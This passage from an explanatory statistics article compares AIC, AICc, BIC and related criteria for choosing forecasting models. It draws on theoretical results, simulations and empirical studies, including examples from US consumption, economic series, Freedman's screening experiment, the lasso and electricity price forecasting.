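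In the cement example from OTexts, the AICc values for ARIMA (−107.3) and exponential smoothing (−0.6) cannot validly be compared, but the two models' forecasts on held-out data can. Over the following 25 quarters, exponential smoothing had the smaller root mean squared error, 0.184 against 0.200, although one test period is weak evidence that it is better for cement.

### Sixteen models of US consumption

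The regressions for US consumption in *Selecting predictors*, from the textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, avoid these problems of comparison. All 16 use the same 187 quarters, the same measure of consumption and the same formula for the score. The four best all include income and savings:

| Drivers besides income and savings | AIC | BIC | Leave-one-out mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
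| Production and unemployment | **−409** | −390 | 0.116 |
| Unemployment | −408 | **−392** | 0.116 |
| Production | −407 | −391 | 0.118 |
| Neither | −389 | −376 | 0.129 |

The model with all four drivers has the lowest AIC, and the model without production has the lowest BIC. The four-driver model also has the lowest AICc, because the correction AICc adds to AIC is small with 187 observations and six parameters.

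The criteria disagree because production and unemployment are strongly negatively correlated, so they carry much of the same information. Adding production to income and savings lowers −2 log-likelihood by about 20, and adding unemployment instead lowers it by about 21. Adding both lowers it by only 24, rather than the 41 or so we would expect if their information were separate. Once unemployment is in the model, adding production therefore lowers it by only about 3 more, which exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 but not BIC's penalty of log 187, or 5.2.

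Production is therefore nearly redundant, although it is related to consumption. As the only driver, it improves AIC from −155 to −220, more than any of the other three does alone. Savings improve AIC by only about 9 points alone, but by about 166 when the other three drivers are already in the model. Consumption is roughly what is left of income after saving, so savings are much more informative once income is in the model. For this reason, *Selecting predictors* advises against dropping a driver because a scatterplot shows no clear relationship.

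It also advises against dropping every driver with a p-value above 0.05, partly because p-values can mislead when drivers are correlated. When George fits the four-driver regression to a longer version of the data, with 198 quarters, two correlated drivers, production and unemployment, have similar p-values of 0.043 and 0.069. Based on the t-statistics, removing unemployment would raise AIC by 1.4 and removing production would raise it by 2.2, so AIC is still lower with both. BIC would fall by 1.9 without unemployment and by 1.1 without production, so removing one of them still improves BIC, but the better one to remove is now unemployment.

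## Choosing between AIC and BIC

In the US consumption regressions, selecting by AIC kept production as a driver and selecting by BIC left it out. The two criteria differ most often over drivers like this one, whose additional contribution is small but possibly real. Which criterion is better for the forecaster depends on what the model is for, how long the series is and how complicated the process behind it is.

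### Two aims

A criterion is consistent if the probability that it picks the smallest true model approaches 1 as the series gets longer. Consistency applies only if one of the candidates is true. A criterion is efficient if, given a long series, the model it picks forecasts about as well as the best candidate. A model's excess error is its expected squared error minus the noise that no model could remove. Under an efficient criterion, the ratio of the chosen model's excess error to the lowest among the candidates approaches 1 as the series gets longer.

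Efficiency does not require a true model, or even a stable choice of model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a forecaster need not worry if the selection keeps switching between models that perform similarly. Stability does matter to someone who wants to know which factors influence the series.

Zhang and colleagues consider it too simple to say that AIC is for forecasting and BIC is for explanation. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) notes that consistency is the stronger property when a true model exists. With enough data, the smallest true model forecasts at least as well as any other candidate. BIC reliably finds that model, so in this situation it is also efficient, whereas AIC is not.

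### Why BIC is consistent and AIC is not

Under AIC, a useless parameter has about a 16% chance of improving the score, however long the series. Under BIC, that chance falls towards zero as the series gets longer, because the penalty for each parameter keeps growing. For a long autoregressive series, when the candidate models include many unnecessary lags, AIC picks the right number of lags only about 71% of the time, and more data will not improve that figure.

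Consistency also means including every driver that has an effect. The evidence for such a driver grows in proportion to n, faster than BIC's log n penalty, so BIC eventually includes it but may need a long series to do so. With noise of variance 1, a driver that shifts the series by 0.1 per standard deviation is worth including from 100 observations. AIC includes it more often than not from about 200, and BIC only from about 650.

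### Why AIC is efficient when the truth is infinitely complex

Suppose that every past value of a series affects the next one, with effects that fade but never reach zero. No autoregression with a limited number of lags is then true, and a longer series justifies using more of them. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, analyses this case. With noise of variance 1, the excess error of a model with k lags is approximately

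k/n + bias(k)

where bias(k) is the error from omitting the remaining lags. A criterion with a penalty of P per lag behaves, in a long series, as though it were minimising

(P − 1) × k/n + bias(k)

The weight on estimation variance is P − 1 because the remaining 1 in the penalty only offsets the improvement in fit that chance produces. AIC has P = 2, so the weight is 1 and the two expressions are identical. BIC has P = log n, so with 1,000 observations it gives estimation variance 5.9 times its proper weight.

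If bias(k) is 1/k², for example, the best model for 1,000 observations has 13 lags and an excess error of 0.019. BIC tends to select 7 lags, which raises the excess error by 45%, to 0.027. With a million observations, BIC's excess error is more than twice the lowest possible. As the sample grows, BIC's excess error therefore falls, but its ratio to the lowest possible excess error rises.

Which criteria are efficient also depends on how fast the bias shrinks. Ing shows that when it shrinks as a power of k, as it does here, only criteria whose penalty approaches 2, such as AICc, are efficient. When it shrinks exponentially, Hannan–Quinn is also efficient, but BIC still isn't.

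### Ing's simulations

Ing tested these results on ARMA(1,1) series, in which each value is φ times the previous value, plus a new random shock, plus θ times the previous shock. Unless θ is zero, such a series is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags, whose coefficients are each θ times the size of the one before. When θ is 0.98, the thirtieth coefficient is still more than half the size of the first, but when θ is 0.4, even the fifth is less than 3% of the first.

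For each combination of φ, θ and series length, Ing simulated 5,000 series, used each criterion to choose the number of lags, and forecast the next value. The table gives AIC's excess error divided by the other criterion's, so figures below 1 mean that AIC forecast better.

| φ | θ | BIC, n = 180 | BIC, n = 1,000 | Hannan–Quinn, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
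| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 2.86 |

AIC clearly beats BIC when θ is 0.8 or more. When θ is 0.4, BIC does better even with 1,000 observations, although the true process is still infinitely complex. BIC's lead shrinks as the series gets longer. In the last row, the true process is an autoregression with one lag, and BIC's excess error is about a quarter of AIC's.

These ratios do not show the absolute size of the differences in error. In the first row, with 1,000 observations, the formula for excess error implies that AIC tends to select about 28 lags and BIC about 12. Their excess errors are 4.6% and 6.9% of the noise variance, a ratio of 0.66, exactly as in the simulation. In the last row, the excess errors are only about 0.1% for BIC and 0.4% for AIC. BIC's fourfold advantage there amounts to 0.3% of the noise variance, compared with 2.3% for AIC's smaller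 relative advantage in the first row.

### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that in regression no single criterion can combine both strengths in one important sense. AIC keeps its worst-case excess error, meaning the largest over all the effects the drivers might have, within a constant multiple of the lowest value that any method could achieve, but no consistent method can do so.

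A single doubtful driver is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the noise has a known variance of 1 and the driver is unrelated to the others. Always including it adds 1/n to the expected squared error. The table shows the added error, multiplied by n, when we use a criterion to decide whether to include the driver.

| Effect of the driver | AIC | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
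| None | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Least favourable | 1.65 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

BIC does better than AIC when the driver is useless, and its advantage grows with n, but its worst case also gets worse. With 100 observations, the effect size at which BIC does worst is about 0.23, which is large enough to matter, and BIC misses it nearly half the time. With 10,000 observations, that effect size is about 0.03.

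Yang's theorem covers every consistent method, including those that have no explicit penalty. If a driver's effect is δ/√n for some fixed δ, its t-statistic averages about δ, however long the series is. A consistent method must exclude useless drivers with a probability approaching 1, so the evidence it requires must grow with n and eventually exceeds what this driver typically provides. Leaving the driver out then adds δ²/n to the error, compared with 1/n from always including it. The ratio between the two, δ², has no upper limit because δ can be any fixed number.

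*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves the same conflict for mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups. When the choice is between one group and two, the ratio of BIC's worst-case error to the lowest achievable worst-case error again grows without limit.

It is debatable how much this conflict should worry a forecaster. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) identifies the effects that cause the conflict and shows that it disappears once they are ruled out. Ruling them out is hard for a series with many drivers, because some of the drivers are likely to have effects close to the limit of what the data can detect.

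*Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) redefines the worst case so that the guarantee must hold even if the number of observations isn't fixed in advance. The best achievable worst-case error is then slightly higher, and a consistent method can attain it. Even under this definition, neither AIC nor BIC is both consistent and able to attain that error. The switch distribution, from *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008), is one method that has both properties. It combines the forecasts of several models and can shift weight from simple models to more complex ones as data accumulate.

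### Procedures that adapt between the two

Yang's theorem does not rule out a more modest goal. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) distinguishes worst-case performance, which allows the true process to vary, from efficiency, which concerns one fixed process as the series gets longer. A procedure that can tell whether the true process is a small model or infinitely complex can be efficient in both cases.

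Ing's two-stage procedure does this as follows:

1. Choose the number of lags with a criterion like BIC, using the whole series.
2. Choose it again with the same criterion, using only an early part of the series.
3. If the two numbers agree, use that number. If they differ, use the number that AIC chooses for the whole series.

The reasoning is that if the true number of lags is finite, a consistent criterion will eventually select it in both samples. If it is infinite, the criterion will keep adding lags as the data accumulate, so the numbers selected in the two samples will almost certainly differ. Ing proves that the procedure is efficient in both cases.

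In the simulations with 1,000 observations, one version of the procedure used about the first 144 for the second step. On the measure used in the table of simulation results, it scored 0.98, 0.97 and 1.00 on the series with a moving-average term, so it forecast about as well as AIC. On the one-lag autoregression it scored 2.74, much better than AIC but worse than BIC, which scored 4.07. With 180 observations, the early part would contain only about 42, so agreement between the two samples would be weaker evidence that the true model is simple.

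*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index for choosing between AIC and BIC in regression. It measures how much removing one term from the selected model worsens the fit, after adjusting for model size. If the selected model is the true one, removing any term makes the fit much worse, and the index grows without limit. If the truth is infinitely complex, removing the last term makes little difference, and the index approaches 1.

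Zhang and colleagues also describe the bridge criterion, which penalizes each additional parameter less than the one before. The kth parameter adds n^(2/3)/k to the penalty. With 100 observations, the fourth adds 5.4, compared with 4.6 under BIC, while the eleventh adds just under 2, about the same as under AIC. The penalty is therefore like BIC's for small models and like AIC's for large ones. The chosen model may be no larger than the one AIC selects, which prevents the falling penalty from letting in too many parameters.

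### Forecasting records

The theory concerns long series, but many economic series have only 40 to 200 observations. Several researchers have therefore compared the criteria on real data, mostly with models that use only a series' own past values.

Granger and Jeon (2004), in *Forecasting Performance of Information Criteria with Many Macro Series*, used AIC and BIC to choose the number of lags in autoregressions for US macroeconomic series. They compared the resulting forecasts with those of a fixed four-lag autoregression and with an equally weighted average of all three. Medel (2012), in *¿Akaike o Schwarz?*, reports that on Granger and Jeon's 215 series AIC chose too many lags and BIC gave better forecasts, but neither beat the four-lag model or the average. A sensible fixed rule may therefore be as good as either criterion for quarterly or monthly economic data.

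Medel's own comparison used 34 series from Chile's quarterly national accounts, from 1986 to 2010. He used each criterion to select ARIMA models with up to four past values and four past errors, fitted them to a moving window of 40 quarters, and forecast one to four quarters ahead. He repeated this for 59 windows and five ways of making each series stationary, which required estimating about 1.6 million models. BIC had the lower root mean squared error in 54% of the comparisons at one quarter ahead, 49% at two, and 55% at both three and four. Medel concludes that BIC forecast better on average, with statistically significant differences mainly at the longer horizons.

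Those percentages are close to even, and a few extreme cases affect the averages. One quarter ahead, under one of the five transformations, AIC's error was 3.7 times BIC's for manufacturing but 0.3 times BIC's for mining. The automatic procedure sometimes produced abnormal forecasts, and Medel left them in because the correction method could have affected the statistical tests. For total GDP, AIC did better one quarter ahead under four of the five transformations. With windows of 40 quarters, using AICc would also have been fairer. The largest models have ten parameters, including the constant and the error variance, and their total penalty is 20 under AIC, 27.6 under AICc and 36.9 under BIC.

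Other results are mixed. Medel cites two studies of Chilean inflation in which AIC forecast better than BIC, and Helmut Lütkepohl's 1985 comparison of more than ten criteria, in which BIC forecast best. BIC's advantage in that comparison shrank at longer horizons, the opposite of what Medel found. *How Informative Are In-Sample Information Criteria to Forecasting?* (Medel, 2013) adds Hannan–Quinn to the Chilean comparison and finds that AIC and BIC outperform it on series without seasonal adjustment.

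In simulations, the true model is known. Medel and Salgado (2012), in *Does BIC Estimate and Forecast Better than AIC?*, generated 1,000 series from an autoregression with six weak lags and used each criterion to choose up to 24 lags. With 100 observations, the median choice was 10 lags for AIC and 1 for BIC, yet their average forecast errors were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.66. With 50 observations, the median was 19 lags for AIC and 17 for BIC, so BIC's larger penalty did not prevent severe overfitting when the largest candidates had nearly half as many lags as there were observations.

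Medel and Salgado found a significant advantage for BIC only with 5,000 observations, where the average errors were 0.91 for BIC and 0.99 for AIC. This result is hard to trust. The median number of lags selected by AIC was 12, when in theory it should have selected the correct six lags about two-thirds of the time. Both criteria's errors were also much larger than with 1,000 observations, although more data should have reduced them.

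For exponential smoothing, Billah, King and colleagues (2005), in *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting*, concluded that information criteria seem to be the best basis for automatic selection, provided the criterion is AIC. But a penalty fixed in advance may not be the best one. Billah, Hyndman and Koehler (2003), in *Empirical Information Criteria for Time Series Forecasting Model Selection*, instead estimated the penalty from forecasting performance on a collection of similar series. On data from the M3 forecasting competition, their criterion beat both AIC and BIC, particularly at longer horizons. Because it needs many similar series, it suits a retailer with thousands of comparable products but not someone with a single series of national electricity demand.

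The largest of these studies suggests that the set of candidate models matters more than the criterion. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to forecast retail demand with less computation, since a chain like Walmart has about 2 billion combinations of product and store. They first used 50,045 monthly series from three forecasting competitions, selecting models with AICc and forecasting 18 months ahead. Using AIC or BIC instead gave very similar conclusions.

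Forecasts were scored by scaled error, which is their mean absolute error divided by that of a simple seasonal forecast on the past data. The average scaled error was 1.046 when choosing among 19 exponential smoothing models and 0.942 when choosing among a balanced set of 8. Most of the improvement came from removing models whose trends grow by a constant percentage, because these sometimes produced absurd forecasts. For ARIMA, the search limited the total number of past values and past errors in a model. A limit of four gave the lowest scaled error, 0.931. A limit of eight gave 0.941 and took about 60 times as long. The forecast intervals were best with a limit of two.

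### When each choice is reasonable

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos argue in their textbook that there is rarely, if ever, a true model to find. Even if there were one, selecting it would not necessarily give the best forecasts, because its parameter estimates might be inaccurate. This is a strong argument against choosing BIC for its consistency, but it does not show that AIC will forecast better. Results from Granger and Jeon and from Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that smaller models often forecast just as well on real series, whether or not they are true.

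Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend asking how complex the true process looks at the available sample size. If a few effects stand out and the rest are too weak to estimate, BIC may forecast better even though every candidate model is false. If the true model is a candidate but has many small effects, AIC may forecast better. Even for the same process, the better criterion can change as the series gets longer. Suppose there are two candidate drivers, one with an effect of 0.1 and one with none, and the noise again has variance 1. BIC forecasts better on average up to about 180 observations, because ignoring both drivers is usually right. AIC is better from there to about 2,100, and then BIC is better again because it includes the real driver and excludes the useless one.

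AIC is a reasonable choice when the forecaster expects many modest influences, or effects that fade slowly over time, and has enough data to estimate a fair number of them. It also suits a forecaster who wants protection against the worst case. Zhang and colleagues note that BIC's excess error can be any number of times larger than AIC's, but not the reverse.

BIC is reasonable when the forecaster expects a few strong effects among a modest number of candidates, or needs the selected drivers to stay the same when new data arrive. If the series is long and the two criteria choose very different models, Zhang and colleagues suggest using an adaptive criterion or deciding between them by cross-validation, which tests models on data left out of the fitting.

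With a short series, the choice is between AICc and BIC, and it matters less. For 40 observations, AICc penalises each of the first ten parameters less than BIC does, and each later parameter more. In the electricity demand example, the model without the three drivers scores better on both criteria.

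## Selecting from many candidate drivers

The penalties in AIC and BIC are suited to comparing a few models that the forecaster chose in advance. With p candidate drivers, each either included or left out, there are 2ᵖ possible regressions. That is 16 for the four drivers of US consumption, about a million for 20 drivers and more than a quadrillion for 50. The more models the forecaster compares, the more the lowest score is likely to reflect luck, and neither penalty corrects for this.

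Adding one useless driver lowers −2 log-likelihood by about 1 on average. But if a forecaster has 50 useless drivers, unrelated to one another, and picks the one that fits best, the reduction is more than 6 in half of all samples. That is larger than the penalty for adding one driver, which is 2 under AIC and 4.6 under BIC with 100 observations.

### Freedman's screening experiment

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how misleading a search for drivers can be when the data contain no relationships. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) describes his experiment. Freedman generated 100 rows and 51 columns of random numbers, using one column as the series and the other 50 as drivers. He regressed the series on all 50 drivers, kept those with p-values below 0.25, and then regressed the series on only the drivers he had kept.

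Freedman repeated this only ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, reran it 1,000 times:

| Average over 1,000 runs | All 50 drivers | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| R², the share of variance explained | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic for all the drivers together | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first R² is high only because there are half as many drivers as observations. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that with pure noise R² is close to p/n. The F test in the first regression correctly shows no evidence of a relationship. In the second it usually shows strong evidence, because the test assumes that the dozen or so retained drivers were chosen without looking at the data.

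Selecting by AIC repeats this mistake in a milder form, since AIC's threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. Lukacs and colleagues used a similar threshold, 0.15, in a stepwise search of 20 drivers that had no effect, with 40 observations. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected drivers contained the true effect, zero, only 42% of the time. In a second test, one driver had a weak effect of 0.05, but its estimated effect averaged 0.168 when the search selected it. A weak driver is more likely to be selected when the sample exaggerates its effect, and the model then overstates its influence on the forecasts. Lukacs and colleagues say that picking the single model with the lowest AICc would give similar results.

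Tippett (2010), in *Predictor selection*, reached the same conclusion with forecasts of winter temperature around the world, based on 42 winters. When he replaced the real predictors with random numbers, the selection methods behaved more alike than differently, and he concluded that all of them can select useless predictors if given enough candidates.

### Penalties that grow with the number of candidates

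One remedy is to make the penalty depend on p, the number of candidate drivers. Dean Foster and Edward George's 1994 risk inflation criterion adds a penalty of 2 log p for each driver in the model, because when p is large, the best of p useless drivers rarely lowers −2 log-likelihood by much more than that. For 50 candidates, the penalty is 7.8 per driver. BIC's penalty reaches that level only with p², or 2,500, observations.

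Extended BIC comes from Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, who consider ordinary BIC too liberal when there are many possible models. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) adds that BIC's consistency depends on a fixed number of candidate terms. For a model with j of the p drivers,

extended BIC = BIC + 2γ log C(p, j)

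where C(p, j) is the number of different models with j drivers. The forecaster sets γ between 0, which gives ordinary BIC, and 1, which is full strength.

The extra term corrects a bias in BIC's prior against models with few drivers. BIC gives every model the same prior probability, but with 50 candidate drivers, far more models contain 25 drivers than one or two. The prior probability that five or fewer drivers matter is therefore about two in a billion. *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models* (2011) explains that extended BIC, at full strength, gives each model size the same prior probability and divides it equally among the models of that size. This raises the prior probability of five or fewer drivers to 12%.

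With 50 candidates and 100 observations, the first driver adds 4.6 + 2 log 50, or 12.4, to the penalty. The second adds 11.0 and the tenth 7.4, because each further driver multiplies the number of possible models by less. Beyond 25 drivers, the amount added to the 4.6 becomes negative, so a forecaster should limit the search to much smaller models.

### Fifty useless drivers

Suppose all 50 drivers are useless and uncorrelated, and there are 100 observations. A driver enters the model if adding it reduces −2 log-likelihood by more than the penalty. The chi-square approximation gives the following results. The last column shows the added squared forecast error as a share of the noise variance.

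| Criterion | Penalty per driver | Expected false inclusions | Chance of at least one | Added forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 7.9 | over 99% | 29% |
| BIC | 4.6 | 1.6 | 80% | 10% |
| Risk inflation | 7.8 | 0.26 | 23% | 2.5% |
| Extended BIC, first step | 12.4 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the noise variance. In practice, each useless driver that gets in lowers SSE, which makes the remaining noise look smaller and the next useless driver look better. Allowing for this raises the expected number of false inclusions to about 13 for AIC and 2.4 for BIC. For AICc it is about 9. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, found that the problem matters in practice once there are more than a quarter as many drivers as observations. (The first author is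 Laurence Freedman, not David.)

### What a large penalty costs

A large penalty also excludes real drivers. A driver with an expected t-statistic of 2.5 is well worth having, since the break-even point for forecasting is about 1. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, its effect is 0.25, and leaving it out adds 0.0625 to the expected squared error, while estimating its coefficient adds only 0.01. Yet the criteria often miss it:

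| Criterion | Chance of missing the driver |
|---|---|
| AIC | 14% |
| BIC | 36% |
| Risk inflation | 62% |
| Extended BIC, first step | 85% |

In Chen and Chen's simulations, extended BIC missed few real drivers and selected few false ones. That can happen when the effects are strong. For example, extended BIC misses a driver with an expected t-statistic of 5 only 7% of the time. Chen and Chen had genetic studies in mind, which have huge numbers of candidates and where a false lead may be expensive to follow up. A forecaster with several moderate drivers has more to lose from leaving them out.

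The best penalty for forecasting therefore depends on how many of the candidate drivers are real, meaning that they actually influence the series. Suppose some of the 50 drivers have an expected t-statistic of 2.5 and the rest are useless. If at most one is real, the first-step penalty of extended BIC gives the lowest expected error. The risk inflation criterion is best for two to four real drivers, BIC for five to eleven, and AIC for twelve or more. With about 24 or more real drivers, using all 50 is better than selecting by AIC. The forecaster does not know how many drivers are real, but often has some idea whether the number is nearer 2 or 20.

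It also helps to start with fewer candidates. Lukacs and colleagues recommend using theory and past research to narrow the set rather than trying every possible model. If a forecaster can cut the list from 50 to 10 without looking at the data, AIC selects about 1.6 useless drivers, the same number as BIC selects from all 50. AIC's chance of missing the real driver is 14%, compared with 36% for BIC, provided the real driver is still on the shorter list.

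### Stepwise search

Comparing every subset of 50 drivers would take about a quadrillion regressions, so forecasters often search one step at a time. A forward search starts with no drivers, adds the one that lowers SSE most, and repeats this until the information criterion stops falling. With 50 drivers, this takes at most 1,276 regressions. A backward search starts with all the drivers and removes them one by one, so it works only when there are fewer drivers than observations.

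A forward search fits fewer regressions than a search of every combination of drivers, but it can still select useless drivers by chance because it picks the best of all the remaining drivers at each step. With 50 useless, uncorrelated drivers, a forward search by AIC selects about as many of them as a full search would.

A forward search can also miss drivers that are useful only together. Suppose electricity demand depends on the difference between the gas price and the electricity price, with an effect of 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Suppose also that both prices have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise variance is 1. Alone, either price appears to have an effect of only 0.1 in absolute value. With 100 observations, its expected t-statistic is about 0.9 in absolute value, so the search will often stop before adding either. Adding both prices, however, lowers −2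 log-likelihood by about 20 on average, far more than BIC's penalty of 9.2 for two drivers. A forecaster who suspects such a relationship can include the price difference as a candidate.

### More drivers than observations

When p is larger than n, no regression can include all the drivers. The search must therefore start from a small model, and it must stop early to avoid overfitting. Ing (2019), in *Model selection for high-dimensional linear regression with dependent observations*, analyses a greedy algorithm that does this:

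1. Find the driver most strongly correlated with the current residuals, which at the start are the series itself, and add it to the model.
2. Refit the regression with all the drivers chosen so far and calculate new residuals.
3. Repeat, up to a limit proportional to the square root of n/log p.
4. Of all the models along the way, choose the one with the lowest high-dimensional AIC.

For a model with j drivers, this criterion is

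(SSE/n) × (1 + s × j × log p / n)

where s is a constant. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by n gives approximately n log(SSE/n) plus a penalty of s log p per driver. If s is 2, this is the same penalty as in the risk inflation criterion. Ing's proof requires s to be above a level that depends on unknown features of the data, so he also offers a way to choose it from the data.

The log p is necessary because the drivers have no natural order. For an autoregression, the forecaster can decide in advance to try one lag, then two, then three, and the estimation variance with m lags is about m/n. Choosing the best m drivers from p candidates increases that variance to the order of m log p/n. In the earlier example with 1,000 observations, the bias with m terms was 1/m², and the best autoregression had 13 lags and an excess error of 0.019. If the constants in Ing's bound are treated as 1, the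 best model chosen from 5,000 unordered drivers uses 6 drivers and has an excess error of 0.079. Searching therefore makes the excess error about four times as large. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, however, since log p only roughly doubles between 50 drivers and 5,000.

Ing proves that the procedure achieves the best possible rate of improvement as n grows, whether a few drivers have strong effects or many have effects that gradually fade. The forecaster does not need to know which is the case. The result also holds for drivers that are correlated over time and for models that include past values of the series, but it gives little indication of how large the error will be in a short series. In *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series*, Hsu, Ing and Tong use a version that ends by trimming the selected set.

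### Correlated drivers

The greedy algorithm can choose the wrong driver when the candidates are strongly correlated. *Forward Regression via Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization for Ultra-High Dimensional Linear Models* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two drivers affect the series and a third does not. In one version, the correlation is 0.89 between the first two drivers and 0.60 between the second and the third.

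The algorithm correctly picks the first driver. Apart from noise, the residuals then have a correlation of 0.96 with the useless driver but only 0.45 with the second real driver, so the algorithm picks the useless driver next. The second real driver looks weak because most of its variation duplicates the first driver's.

Forward regression avoids this mistake by comparing only the part of each driver that the drivers already selected cannot explain. The correlations are then 1.00 for the real driver and 0.98 for the useless one. Chen and colleagues propose a faster and more numerically stable way to do this calculation.

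With a short series, noise could easily reverse the order of two such similar figures, but the mistake would hardly affect the forecast. Using the useless driver instead of the real one adds about 0.008 to the squared error, less than the 0.01 added by estimating one coefficient from 100 observations with a noise variance of 1.

This is why the selected set is often unstable while the forecasts are not. Suppose two drivers have a correlation of 0.9 and only one has an effect, with an expected t-statistic of 2.5. The driver with no effect fits better in about 29% of samples. Another year of data could therefore change the selection, even if the series still behaves the same way.

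The substitution is harmless only while the correlation lasts. Household income and the number of air conditioners may rise together for years and then stop doing so. In the two-driver example with 100 observations, using the wrong driver adds about 0.012 to the squared error while the correlation stays at 0.9. If the correlation falls to zero, it adds about 0.11, which is more than the 0.06 added by leaving out both drivers. When two drivers score almost equally well, the forecaster should therefore prefer the one that there is better reason to believe affects the series.

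### Drivers that vary randomly

AICc assumes that the new observations have the same driver values as the old ones. That is reasonable for a trend or a seasonal pattern, but next winter's temperatures will not repeat those of the last ten winters. New values can fall where the data provide little information about the drivers' effects, so errors in the coefficients cause larger forecast errors.

Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, gives the exact size of this effect for normally distributed drivers. In a regression with m drivers and no intercept, the expected squared error on new data is the noise variance multiplied by

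(n − 1)/(n − 1 − m)

where the noise includes the influence of any omitted drivers. With fixed driver values the multiplier is 1 + m/n. For 8 drivers and 40 observations, the two figures are 1.26 and 1.20. For 50 drivers and 100 observations, they are 2.02 and 1.50.

Deriving AICc with the larger error gives a larger penalty. Timothy DelSole and Michael Tippett published a correction of this kind in 2021. In the 40-observation example, if the trend and season are fixed but the three drivers vary randomly, the larger model's penalty rises from 24.0 to 25.8, which increases the smaller model's lead from 2.5 points to 4.3.

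For squared error, Leeb's results point the other way. AICc measures the quality of the whole forecast distribution, so it also penalises errors in the estimated variance. A forecaster who needs only a point forecast does not have to pay for those errors. Leeb recommends generalised cross-validation (GCV), which despite its name needs only one fit:

GCV = (SSE/n)/(1 − m/n)²

The logarithm of GCV, multiplied by n, is on the same scale as the other scores. The table shows how much 50 drivers add to each score's penalty when there are 100 observations.

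| Score | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| AIC | 100 |
| GCV | 139 |
| AICc | 210 |
| BIC | 230 |
| AICc corrected for random drivers | 319 |

For point forecasts with random drivers, the penalty should therefore be larger than AIC's but smaller than AICc's. When the scores are converted to estimates of squared error, AIC gives about 0.7 times the true value in this case, AICc 2.1 times and BIC 2.5 times. The corrected AICc is more suitable for prediction intervals, which depend on the estimated variance. With only a few drivers and a long series, GCV and both versions of AICc have nearly the same penalty as AIC.

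In Leeb's simulations, GCV was the only score that consistently tracked the true forecast error. AICc sometimes selected a good model, but did badly when the best model included all 1,000 drivers. Leeb used independent observations and set the standard deviation of the drivers' combined effect at five times that of the noise. A signal that strong favours large models far more than most economic data would.

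With GCV, too, a model can be selected partly by luck. When Leeb used GCV to search about a million models with 1,300 observations, it tended to understate the error of the larger ones. His guarantee requires the logarithm of the number of models to be small compared with n(1 − r)³, where n is the number of observations and r is the largest model's number of drivers divided by n. If models can include any combination of 20 drivers and there are 1,000 observations, the logarithm is 14 and n(1 − r)³ is 941. With 50 drivers and 100 observations, they are 35 and 12.5, so the guarantee is of no use.

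### The lasso

The lasso combines selection and estimation. Instead of minimising SSE alone, it minimises

SSE + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

When λ is zero, the lasso is the same as least squares. As λ increases, the coefficients shrink and more of them become exactly zero. The forecaster fits the lasso at perhaps a hundred values of λ, and so compares a hundred models instead of 2ᵖ. To choose among them by BIC, the forecaster counts each nonzero coefficient as a parameter. *Forecasting Electricity Spot Prices using Lasso* (2015) does this separately for each hour of the day.

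The same λ controls both which drivers the lasso excludes and how much it shrinks the coefficients of the rest. If the drivers are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.2, a coefficient of 0.15 becomes zero and one of 0.5 becomes 0.3. A λ large enough to exclude the useless drivers therefore also shrinks the coefficients of the real ones.

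Choosing λ by cross-validation often lets in some useless drivers but shrinks the coefficients of the real ones less. In simulations of a spatial model, *Inference on Dynamic Spatial Autoregressive Models with Change Point Detection* (2024) found that BIC excluded useless terms much more reliably than cross-validation, while both kept nearly all the real ones. These simulations tested whether each method identified the right terms, and the ranking can differ for forecast accuracy.

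Correlation also makes the lasso less reliable. *Electricity Price Forecasting using Sale and Purchase Curves* (2015) warns that lasso estimates generally converge more slowly when the data are strongly correlated or the process changes over time, both of which are true of electricity prices.

### A test on electricity prices

In the day-ahead market, traders buy and sell electricity for each hour of the following day. The review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes several ways to choose λ, including a separate validation period, cross-validation, and AIC or BIC. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (Uniejewski, 2024) compares BIC with cross-validation on prices from Germany and Spain.

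Uniejewski forecast the price for every hour from the end of 2016 to the end of 2021, refitting the models each day to the previous 728 days of data. The small model for Germany had 17 terms, including recent prices, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, and the day of the week. The large model had 277 because it used the prices and forecasts for all 24 hours to predict each hour. The Spanish models had 16 and 229 terms. He estimated each model with the lasso and nine other penalties on the coefficients.

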